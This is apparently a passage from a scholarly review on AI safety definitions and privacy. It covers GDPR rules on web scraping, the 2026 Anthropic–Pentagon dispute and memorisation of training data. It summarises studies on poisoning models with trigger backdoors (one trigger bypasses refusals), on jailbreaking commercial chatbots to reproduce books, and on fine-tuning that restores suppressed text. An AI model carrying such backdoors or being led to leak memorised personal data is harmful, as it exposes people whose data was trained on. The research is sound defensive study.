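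That last judgement is hard to reconcile with the main text, which lists the same technique among attacks on confidentiality. The judgement also understates the harm. If a model was trained only on records from an HIV clinic, anyone who finds out that a man's record was in the training data knows his diagnosis.

### Accidents and adversaries

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, and AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Habli makes a similar distinction, but Lin and colleagues stress a technical reason for it, which is that accidents and attacks need different defences.

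They illustrate this with a message from one person to another. Suppose a hospital sends a pharmacy a message, *m*, prescribing 10 mg of a drug, and noise on the line changes the 10 to 90. The hospital can guard against this by also sending a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number that a public formula produces from the message. The pharmacy applies the formula to the message it received, and if the result differs from *S*, it knows that something has changed. A checksum does not stop an attacker, who can alter the dose and send a new checksum that matches. To guard against an attacker, the hospital needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which also depends on a secret key, *k*, that only the hospital and the pharmacy hold. An attacker without the key cannot produce a code the pharmacy will accept.

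The checksum is indeed useless against an attacker, but the authentication code would also catch the noise. Some protections for personal information likewise work against both accidents and attacks. Encrypting a laptop, for example, protects the patients' files on it whether a nurse leaves it on a train or a burglar takes it.

Lin and colleagues accept that safety and security affect each other. If an attacker hijacks a self-driving car and it crashes, the hijacking is a security breach and the crash is a safety failure. A safety flaw can also weaken security. If a chatbot follows instructions too readily, an attacker can exploit that flaw to extract sensitive information.

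Privacy is hard to place in this division. Lin and colleagues' table of healthcare risks lists patients' data privacy under security, with the example of an attacker who steals records. But by their own definitions, and by Habli's, a mistaken disclosure belongs under safety. Lawful profiling is even harder to place, because no adversary has interfered with the system and the company learns what it intended to learn.

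*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, adopts the definitions of Lin and colleagues but organises its material by remedy. It groups security with privacy because both rely on access rules, encryption and monitoring. Engineers may find that grouping more useful, but access rules don't protect a person whose profile is sold by a broker to authorised buyers.

### Objections and replies

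Critics of a wide definition usually argue that it dilutes priorities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about superintelligence and human extinction, and to the influence of effective altruism, a movement that regards reducing such risks as a long-term moral priority. People who share that priority have reason to worry, because a foundation that can fund ten projects and chooses five on data protection must turn away five that might have made extinction less likely. Qi and colleagues describe a panel of the US National AI Advisory Committee at which some speakers worried about expanded definitions of AI safety, while others replied that the work required a wider scope.

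Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that their definition only stops work on catastrophes from getting priority automatically. If that work prevents more harm than the alternatives, a funder who ranks projects by the harm they prevent will still put it first. They suspect that it does not prevent more harm, but give no estimates.

Their answer assumes that a funder can make the comparison. Nobody can calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe from a record of past ones, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that already exist. A funder who wants to see results may therefore drift towards work on present harms, even if a tiny reduction in the risk of catastrophe would be worth more. This is a good reason to set money aside for catastrophic risks but a weaker reason to change the definition, because a foundation can protect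 part of its budget and still regard privacy as part of AI safety.

Privacy and security also have their own experts and laws. ETSI leaves data protection to data protection law, and people who understand neural networks may know nothing about medical confidentiality. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow one piece of research to belong to several fields, so privacy research can count as AI safety and still be work for privacy lawyers. The practical danger is that each group will assume another is dealing with the problem.

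Qi and colleagues give several examples of this happening to security. The United States already required makers of medical devices to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed a law on it in 2022. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries. In a 2023 technical report on a language model, Touvron and colleagues used the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and none of the five uses was about attacks on AI.

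Translation makes such gaps more likely. Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each use one word for both safety and security, so governments could sign an agreement on "AI safety" and later find they disagree about whether it covers attacks. Qi and colleagues take this lesson from nuclear diplomacy, where the United States often found safety techniques easier to share than security information, which could reveal its own weaknesses.

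These examples show that people overlook security when nobody names it, but not that it has to be named as part of "safety". American lawmakers closed the gap in medical devices by adding a security duty, without redefining safety. A list like NIST's could do the same for privacy, as long as whoever turns it into law copies the whole list.

A wide definition might also let a company present legally required measures, such as encrypting its database and publishing a privacy notice, as an investment in AI safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated a related problem, in which developers present improvements in a model's general ability as improvements in its safety. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the scores on tests of subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge into one ability score, using the first principal component (the weighted sum along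 which the models differed most). They then measured how closely the models' ranking by ability matched their ranking on tests that researchers use for safety.

Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers use to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with models' ability. Ren and colleagues regarded anything below 40% as low. A developer could therefore improve its "alignment" score simply by training a more capable model.

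The study concerns ability, so it applies to legal compliance only by analogy. It does suggest that a company should get credit only for reducing harm beyond what it would have done anyway, a test the privacy notice would fail. But the study's result is also a problem for a narrow definition, because alignment is central to the narrow field and its tests were open to the same abuse. Harding and Kirk-Giannini similarly argue that if AI safety covers only future catastrophes, developers can talk about it while resisting effective regulation.

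### Mass surveillance

Privacy harms can be large, though the dilution objection usually assumes they are small. A government that watches its whole population harms millions of people at once, even if exposing one medical record does little harm compared with a pandemic. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside list large-scale surveillance among the catastrophic risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many of the catastrophes on such lists are larger versions of harms that researchers on social harms already study.

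The subject came up in a contract dispute in 2026. Pete Hegseth, who runs the US Defense Department (also called the Department of War), told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to drop its contractual prohibitions on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance inside the United States. According to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*, he set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on 27 February and threatened to stop using Claude and to penalise the company under national security powers. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) describes the Pentagon's demand as "every lawful use".

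Anthropic said it supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but it refused to give up either prohibition. *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* (Ford, 2026) quotes the company's view that mass domestic surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values".

The Pentagon also made a safety argument. In March it excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, and it later defended the decision by arguing that lives might be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government offered evidence of Claude refusing to answer questions from researchers at one agency. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington found the concern reasonable, with one judge dissenting, and held that the relevant procurement law did not require the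 supplier to have hostile intent.

A California judge had reached the opposite result in August under a different law, calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The law in the California case deals with risks from an "adversary", whereas the law in the Washington case covers "any person" (Mondaq, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

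The dispute was about what a contract would permit, and it does not show that anyone used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. But it is relevant to the claim that privacy can be left to privacy law. If the Pentagon wanted only lawful uses, Anthropic's prohibition mattered most where the law would have allowed the surveillance. The Accident conception would not cover such surveillance either, because a system that watches everyone is doing what its owner wants.

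The harm-based definition does better but may still miss part of the objection to mass surveillance. People oppose it partly because it gives the watcher power, even over people it doesn't otherwise injure. Anthropic's phrase about democratic values seems closer to that concern than to the number of people harmed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini divide this subject in two by putting surveillance inside AI safety and questions of power outside it.

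### Direct harms, enabling failures and conflicts

Four invented cases show where the definitions differ. An employee of a company that runs an AI therapist misconfigures a server, and anyone on the internet can read the patients' transcripts. Thieves copy the weights of a model that can help people design weapons. An attacker takes control of a self-driving car and crashes it, injuring the passenger. A data broker lawfully uses a model to infer that a man is depressed, then sells the inference. In the table, "intent-based" refers to the definitions of Lin and colleagues and "harm-based" to that of Harding and Kirk-Giannini.

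| Case | Physical | Accident | Catastrophic | Intent-based | Harm-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed therapy transcripts | Only if the exposure damages someone's health | Doubtful: unintended, but the server failed and the AI did not | No: too small | Safety, since nobody attacked | Yes |
| Stolen weights | Only as a step towards injury or damage | No: the theft is deliberate | Yes, if the model is dangerous enough | Security | Yes, because of what the thieves could do |
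| Hijacked car | Yes | No: an attacker caused the crash | No for one car; perhaps for a whole fleet | Security breach leading to a safety failure | Yes |
| Lawful, intrusive profiling | No, unless injury follows | No: the model works as intended | No for one man; possibly for a whole population | Neither fits well | Yes, if the profile harms him |

Only the harm-based definition covers all four cases, and it covers them for different reasons. Exposing the transcripts is a direct harm, because strangers can read what the patients said in confidence even if nothing more happens. The theft of the weights is an enabling failure, because nobody outside the company is worse off if the thieves delete them without running the model.

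The hijacked car also involves an enabling failure, although only seconds may separate the break-in from the crash. The profile is a direct harm if the man has a legitimate claim that the broker should not infer his state of mind and sell that information. This holds even if he never used the broker's system. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting called the Columbia Convening, criticises discussions of AI safety for concentrating on users and neglecting the people systems make decisions about.

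A single event can be both. If a blackmailer finds the transcripts and threatens the patients, the exposure has also enabled a crime.

This distinction narrows the dispute over definitions. Someone who cares only about physical injury has reason to protect the car's software, and someone who cares only about catastrophe has reason to protect the weights, even if neither believes that privacy or security matters for its own sake. They disagree with Harding and Kirk-Giannini mainly about direct harms, as in the cases of the transcripts and the profile, where the loss of privacy may be the only injury.

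The distinction also affects what a company should do. After an enabling failure, there may still be time to prevent the worst harm, for example by letting the passenger cut the car's power. A direct harm, such as a stranger reading a transcript, has no later step to interrupt, so the company has to act earlier, by keeping fewer transcripts or none.

A conflict of aims is a different problem, and it can arise when nothing has failed. The carmaker, for example, might record every journey to detect hijackings, and so accumulate information about where its customers go. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, one side spoke of surveillance and the other of lives lost in an operation. Under the Physical conception, only the lives count as a matter of safety, so the case for privacy has to rest on other grounds. The harm-based definition counts both, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer no way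 to weigh a loss of privacy against a risk of death.

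## Collecting and preparing data

Developers train language models mostly on text that people wrote for other purposes. They obtain it mainly by copying public websites (scraping), paying a platform or publisher for access (licensing), and keeping what users type into the developers' own chatbots. Staff and contractors then label some of the material, for example by marking which of two answers is better, and filter out what the developer does not want.

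Suppose a woman once asked a patients' forum about the side effects of an antipsychotic drug. She used a nickname but mentioned her town and her employer. Her question could enter a training set through scraping or licensing, and she would probably never find out.

### From the web page to the training set

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft adopted on 7 July, divide scraping into four steps. The developer first chooses its sources and decides what to exclude. Software then copies the pages into the developer's storage. Cleaning then removes duplicates and leftover web code. Finally, the developer drops low-quality pages and puts the rest into a usable format.

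The first step matters most for privacy. A targeted scrape might take only pages on one topic or in one language. An untargeted scrape starts with a short list of addresses, then adds and follows every link it finds, so it can grow to cover a large part of the internet. The developer then has little idea whose information it holds. The company could collect the woman's question without anyone there having heard of the forum.

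Licensing gives the developer a clearer record of where its text came from, but the woman is not a party to the contract between the developer and the platform. Labelling can also expose her illness to strangers, such as a contractor who grades a chatbot's answers to her question. She wrote to other patients to get advice, so in Nissenbaum's terms both the recipient and the use have changed.

### Consent and notice

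The EDPB thinks that scrapers will rarely be able to rely on consent, because they have no relationship with the people concerned and usually cannot identify them all. Posting something publicly does not amount to consent to scraping for a particular purpose, and neither does a website's failure to use robots.txt, a file websites can use to ask automated visitors to stay away. Some people don't know that information about them is online, for example when a relative has written about them on a forum.

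The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, normally requires an organisation to tell people that it has obtained their data. A developer can publish a general notice instead if telling each person would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. For example, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says that a developer that gathers twenty years of posts from social media and forums, without direct identifiers, need not contact the thousands or millions of people who wrote them. But a developer that gathers two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 people, and has their names and email addresses, must tell each of them. The exception is sensible given the effort involved, but it means that people are least likely to hear about the largest collections.

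Scraping can also affect people who are never identified. The EDPB warns that indiscriminate collection may make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves. A patient who stops asking questions online, for example, is worse off even before any developer trains a model.

### The legitimate interest test

The GDPR allows an organisation to use personal data only if it has one of six legal grounds. Private developers who scrape the web usually rely on "legitimate interest". The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how this applies to AI models. The developer must meet three conditions:

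1. It, or a third party, has a legitimate interest. The interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real rather than speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
2. The data are necessary for that interest. If the developer could reach the same goal with a model that involves no personal data, or in another less intrusive way, it fails this condition.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override the developer's interest. Lawyers call this the balancing test.

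Most of the difficulty lies in the third condition. Regulators consider how private the data are, how the developer collected them, how people might be affected and what those people could reasonably expect. What people can reasonably expect depends partly on the source website, its privacy settings, their relationship with the developer and the possible later uses of the model. This approach is close to contextual integrity, and it includes the "use" condition that Datta wanted Nissenbaum to add.

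The forum post would weigh heavily in the woman's favor because it concerns her health and she wrote it for other patients. The developer could strengthen its case by adding safeguards that the law doesn't already require, such as excluding patients' forums. The woman would also have a right to object, although the EDPB concedes that people find this right hard to exercise against scrapers. Removing her data from the model after it has been trained is even harder.

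The GDPR also prohibits, in principle, the use of "special categories" of data, which include health, religion and sexual orientation, unless a specific exception applies. The EDPB suggests that developers may be able to rely on a European court ruling about search engines if they collect such data only incidentally and take measures to exclude them. A developer that deliberately scraped patients' forums would struggle to show that it collected health data incidentally.

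Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the EDPB for admitting that a scraper may not know what it has collected, but complains that the draft's requirements do not always account for this. The complaint is fair when a developer has tried to narrow what it collects. It is weaker as a defence of untargeted scraping, because a company that cannot say what data it collected has trouble showing that it needed that data. The EDPB accepted comments on the draft until 30 October, so the details may change.

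### The proposal to amend the test

The European Commission wants to change the GDPR. Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR* describes the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission published on 19 November 2025. One proposed provision, Article 88c, stated that an organisation's use of personal data to develop or operate AI "may be pursued for legitimate interests" where necessary.

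The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, changed their position on the article several times. In April 2026 they opposed it, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the matter as settled. According to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*, the Council's presidency moved the idea into a recital (an explanatory passage) in May, and the next presidency restored it as Article 88 bis on 3 September. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council agreed its position on 21 October. Negotiations will start only when the European Parliament has its own position, according to the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the Council and Parliament agree on a law, the existing test applies.

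Critics disagree about how much the article would change. The Austrian campaign group noyb says the article would presume that anyone who uses or trains AI has an overriding legitimate interest. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that noyb expects this to cover decades-old chats and posts, including those of people who were never an AI company's customers. Noyb's chairman, Max Schrems, complains in Cybernews' *EU AI data plan could open Europeans’ data to Big Tech* that something illegal in a spreadsheet would become legal with an AI agent.

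European Law Blog, which examined the Council's text of 2 October, argues more narrowly that the Commission's version would have declared the interest legitimate for a whole technology at once. The necessity and balancing tests would formally remain, but an automatic "yes" on legitimacy could influence their results. According to the blog, the Council's shorter version reduces this problem but does not solve it. On this reading, the woman's forum post would still be subject to a balancing test, and Schrems's comparison goes too far.

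The Commission's article mentioned only the interests of the organisation handling the data. It might not have covered a forum that licensed its users' posts as training data, because the interest in building the model belongs to the developer. The Council's text adds the interests of third parties, so it covers such a forum too. It also covers the "operation" of AI, which includes the prompts people type and whatever those prompts reveal about others.

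There is a similar dispute over nicknames and other pseudonyms. Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the Council kept the definition of personal data, while noyb says the text would narrow it. Both descriptions have some basis. According to Lewis Silkin, a new article would clarify that the same data can be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A developer that licensed the forum's posts without account details might claim to be such a recipient, but the woman's town and employer could help identify her, which would weaken that claim.

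### Chats as training data

A chatbot company can ask its users for permission to train on their data, which a scraper cannot, but in 2025 the large developers mostly offered a way to opt out instead. OpenAI trained on conversations from its consumer ChatGPT plans unless the user opted out. Anthropic had not previously trained on ordinary consumer chats. In August 2025 it told users of its free and individual paid plans to choose whether it could train on new and resumed chats, with the setting on by default. Both companies excluded business customers' data by default. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train on European adults' public posts and their conversations with its AI assistant, and offered a form for objecting.

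Business customers therefore got by default the protection that individuals had to request. Under the GDPR, a setting that is already switched on does not count as consent, so a company with such a default in Europe needs another legal ground, such as legitimate interest. Its case is stronger than a scraper's in that users have a relationship with the company and can learn its terms, but the data can be more sensitive, because people tell chatbots things they would never post on a forum.

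The user's permission also does not cover other people mentioned in the conversation. A man who asks a chatbot how to support his wife through a psychotic episode can agree to the use of his own words, but not to the use of her medical history.

### Data poisoning

Scraping also exposes developers to data poisoning. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an unrealistic amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

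The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens, or fragments of words, per parameter, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to each training set. Each planted document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

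Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data was enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, but 100 did not work. The poisoned models wrote normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt and then produced gibberish. Training the largest models on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest did not protect them.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training data was:

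(250 × 1,680) ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016

That is 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish output, an availability problem, because they could measure it before the model had learned to follow instructions. They also tested something closer to an enabling failure by further training (fine-tuning) Llama 3.1 8B, a finished chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of planted examples again mattered much more than their share, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. To do this to a commercial model, an attacker would have to reach its fine-tuning data, a smaller dataset that the developer controls more closely, perhaps by infiltrating a contractor that supplies the examples. There is much less research on how practical this is than on attacks through the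 web.

The experiments undermine the assumption that a larger training set dilutes the effect of poisoned documents, but they do not show that 250 web pages could compromise a leading chatbot. The researchers trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters from scratch. They did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In another experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. More complicated behaviour may also require more poisoned documents.

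ETSI requires records of data sources as a precaution against poisoning, and these records can also help protect privacy. The EDPB recommends publishing a searchable list of the addresses of scraped pages, with the dates of collection. The woman could then check whether her forum was scraped. But an attacker could also use the list to see which sites a developer scrapes and when.

### Filtering for privacy and for dangerous knowledge

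Developers can remove unwanted text before training. For privacy, the EDPB advises them to exclude certain sites from the start, such as social networks used mainly by children, and to search the rest for telephone numbers, social security numbers and other data with a recognisable format. This search would miss the woman's post, which contains no such number, so the developer would also need software that recognises what a passage is about.

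O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used that approach to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of language models. They focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but an attacker can undo this with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. They wanted to know whether a model never trained on the material would be harder to alter for dangerous uses.

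Their filter has two stages. The first looks for terms from a list that another language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. The second stage is a small classifier, a model trained to sort texts into categories, which selects which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

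They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on unfiltered data. For another, a "strong" filter used only the word list and discarded every document it flagged, removing 8.42% of documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A "weak" filter did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

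The researchers tested the models with questions about harmless biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge. They had to discard many multiple-choice questions that a model could answer by guesswork, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. On a harder version, in which the model never sees the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge outside biology. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times what earlier defences withstood.

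O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not many, and that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run more. They expect attackers to have the most difficulty finding good training data. Their models were also small and could not hold a conversation.

The results are somewhat encouraging for privacy. Other researchers have found that filtering out toxic text does not reliably make models safer. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. A person's address or diagnosis is such a fact, although they did not test personal data. However, a weapons filter may still be useful if it misses a few biology papers, while one missed post may be enough to expose the woman. A filter against poisoning must also miss very little, since one that caught 90% of 2,500 planted documents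 would leave 250.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and put the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered one. Adding "circuit breaking", a form of later training that disrupts how a model processes chosen topics, made them much worse at using the summaries. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the summaries.

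A chatbot with a search tool has the same weakness with personal information. The developer may have filtered out the woman's post, but if the forum is still online, the chatbot can find the post and connect her town and employer with her name.

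## Personal data retained by trained models

No filter catches everything, so the woman's question about her antipsychotic drug may well reach the training set. The developer could delete that set after training and still hold her personal data in the model's weights because of memorisation. Memorisation is a model's retention of specific training text or images that someone can later reproduce.

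### Why models memorise

A language model learns to predict the next token of its training text through repeated adjustments to its weights, each of which makes the correct token more likely. It mostly learns general patterns and information, such as grammar and well-known facts. But no general pattern predicts the digits of a stranger's phone number, so the model can get them right only by retaining them. If the number appears on fifty web pages, training adjusts the weights toward it fifty times. Researchers do not fully understand why a model retains some passages and loses others.

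Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured how memorisation varies with repetition in the training data, model size and prompt length. They used the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte text collection. They gave each model the start of a passage from the Pile and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Because they chose many passages that are repeated in the Pile, their percentages do not measure how much of it a model retains.

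A model ten times larger reproduced about 19 percentage points more of the passages tested from the Pile. The largest model completed 33% of them after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after a prompt of 450. Passages that occurred more often in the Pile were also easier to recover, from two copies to about 900. The models rarely reproduced text with only a few copies, but because they sometimes did, removing duplicates reduces memorization but doesn't eliminate it.

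Carlini and colleagues also checked that the larger models were not just better at guessing. They gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older family of models trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

A question that the woman posted once on one forum is therefore at fairly low risk. The risk rises if other patients quoted it or if copies of the forum exist elsewhere. A model is more likely to reproduce the post when the prompt contains more of its text, which protects her against strangers, who do not know how it begins. She has much less protection against a former partner who read the post and remembers the opening.

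### Extraction and membership inference

Extraction means recovering training text from a model. Membership inference means working out whether the developer used a particular record to train the model, and it need not recover any text. Someone who extracted a woman's post would learn what she wrote, while someone who used membership inference would already need a copy of the post and would learn only that it was in the training set. That may be trivial if the model was trained on a general web scrape, but not if it was trained only on an HIV clinic's records, because it would reveal that the person was a patient there.

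Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that extraction worked on GPT-2. They identified about 600 memorised passages by hand, from 40 gigabytes of training text, a minimum because they could count only what they had found and checked. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues used a simple repetitive prompt to extract training text from ChatGPT, a commercial product. OpenAI had not published its training data, so the researchers counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched a large collection of text the company had probably used. According to *TRAP* (2026), a study of personal data in fine-tuned models, the text recovered in this early work included contact details.

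A model that produces a passage from its training data has not necessarily memorised it. A chatbot asked to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, give a less obvious example. Earlier researchers had searched for short prompts that made a model produce a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues repeated this successfully with Llama 2, then got the model to produce a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

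They propose comparing each suspected passage with similar passages that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training ended. A score measures how likely the model is to produce each passage. With *N* unseen passages as controls, the test computes:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspected passage) ÷ (N + 1)

If four of 999 controls score at least as high as the suspected passage, p is 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5%. A low value is evidence of memorisation, provided the controls are comparable to the passage. A high value does not rule out memorisation, because another prompt might still make the model produce the passage.

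Comparison with unseen text matters most for short passages. On Wikipedia text, the model OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of passages from its training data, but also for 1.84% of passages it had never seen. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore predictable text. Phone numbers and email addresses are about this short, so memorisation of such personal details is much harder to establish than memorisation of a long paragraph.

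### Books

Much of the recent evidence concerns books, because of the copyright lawsuits against AI companies. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models. They took overlapping passages of 100 tokens along the whole length of each book, used the first 50 tokens as a prompt, and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

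P(continuation) = P(token 1) × P(token 2) × … × P(token 50)

A model that gives each token in a 50-token passage a 90% chance has only about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of reproducing the whole passage. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or about one attempt in a thousand. They extracted only copyright notices and popular quotations from books published after the models were trained.

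Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, was the main exception. It had memorised about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from the books in its training data, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. The researchers used the model to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book from only its first few words.

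An average memorisation rate can conceal the privacy risk to individuals. A developer might truthfully report that its model memorised under 1% of its training data, but that would not reassure someone whose records were in that 1%. Estimates of the rate also vary widely. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier figures from 0.1% to 10%, each specific to a particular model, dataset and method.

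The amount of text extracted also depends on the tester's effort. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

Companies that sell access to a chatbot can add protections that an open-weight model lacks, such as training it to refuse and blocking copied text in its answers. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, asked for a word-for-word continuation, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a jailbreak that tries many variations of a request.

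Researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words in the right order. They recovered 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. The Claude run cost about $120 and the Gemini run under $3. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less, and they recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had been trained.

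Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, got around such protections by fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, a plausible task for a writing assistant. They then gave the models summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. After fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models reproduced long passages by more than 30 other authors, including one passage of over 460 words.

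Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. This suggests that fine-tuning restored access to text the models already held. A further test on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published as both a raw model and a finished assistant, supports this. The raw model readily reproduced books, the assistant hardly did, and fine-tuning the assistant brought most of the text back.

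The headline figure, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, needs more caution because Liu and colleagues counted every match of five or more words across 100 attempts per passage. In the tests on unrelated authors, matches of five to nine words made up 76.6% of the words counted, and matches of more than 50 words only 5.6%. Liu and colleagues did check that chance alone would produce far lower scores, but the long passages are still the better evidence. Some books had many of them. GPT-4o, for example, reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in stretches of more than 50 words.

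### Contact details and other personal facts

Evidence about books may exaggerate the privacy risk to ordinary people, because a best-selling novel has thousands of copies and quotations online, while most people's details appear in a few places. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that earlier studies of leaked contact details exaggerated this risk.

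One study tested three models in 32 languages, using names, email addresses and phone numbers from the models' public training data. When given the 100 tokens that came before an email address, the largest model completed the address 1.08% of the time. For phone numbers, the figure was 0.23%. The study also measured how much of each answer already appeared in the prompt. This overlap averaged 90% for the email addresses that the model got right and 50% for those it got wrong. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two.

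When the researchers excluded prompts that revealed much of the answer, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language. If a prompt names Anna Berg and her employer, for example, any stranger could guess that her email address is "anna.berg" at the company's domain, so a model that produces it has exposed nothing it learned from her record. Asking the models for lists of personal addresses and numbers also recovered very little.

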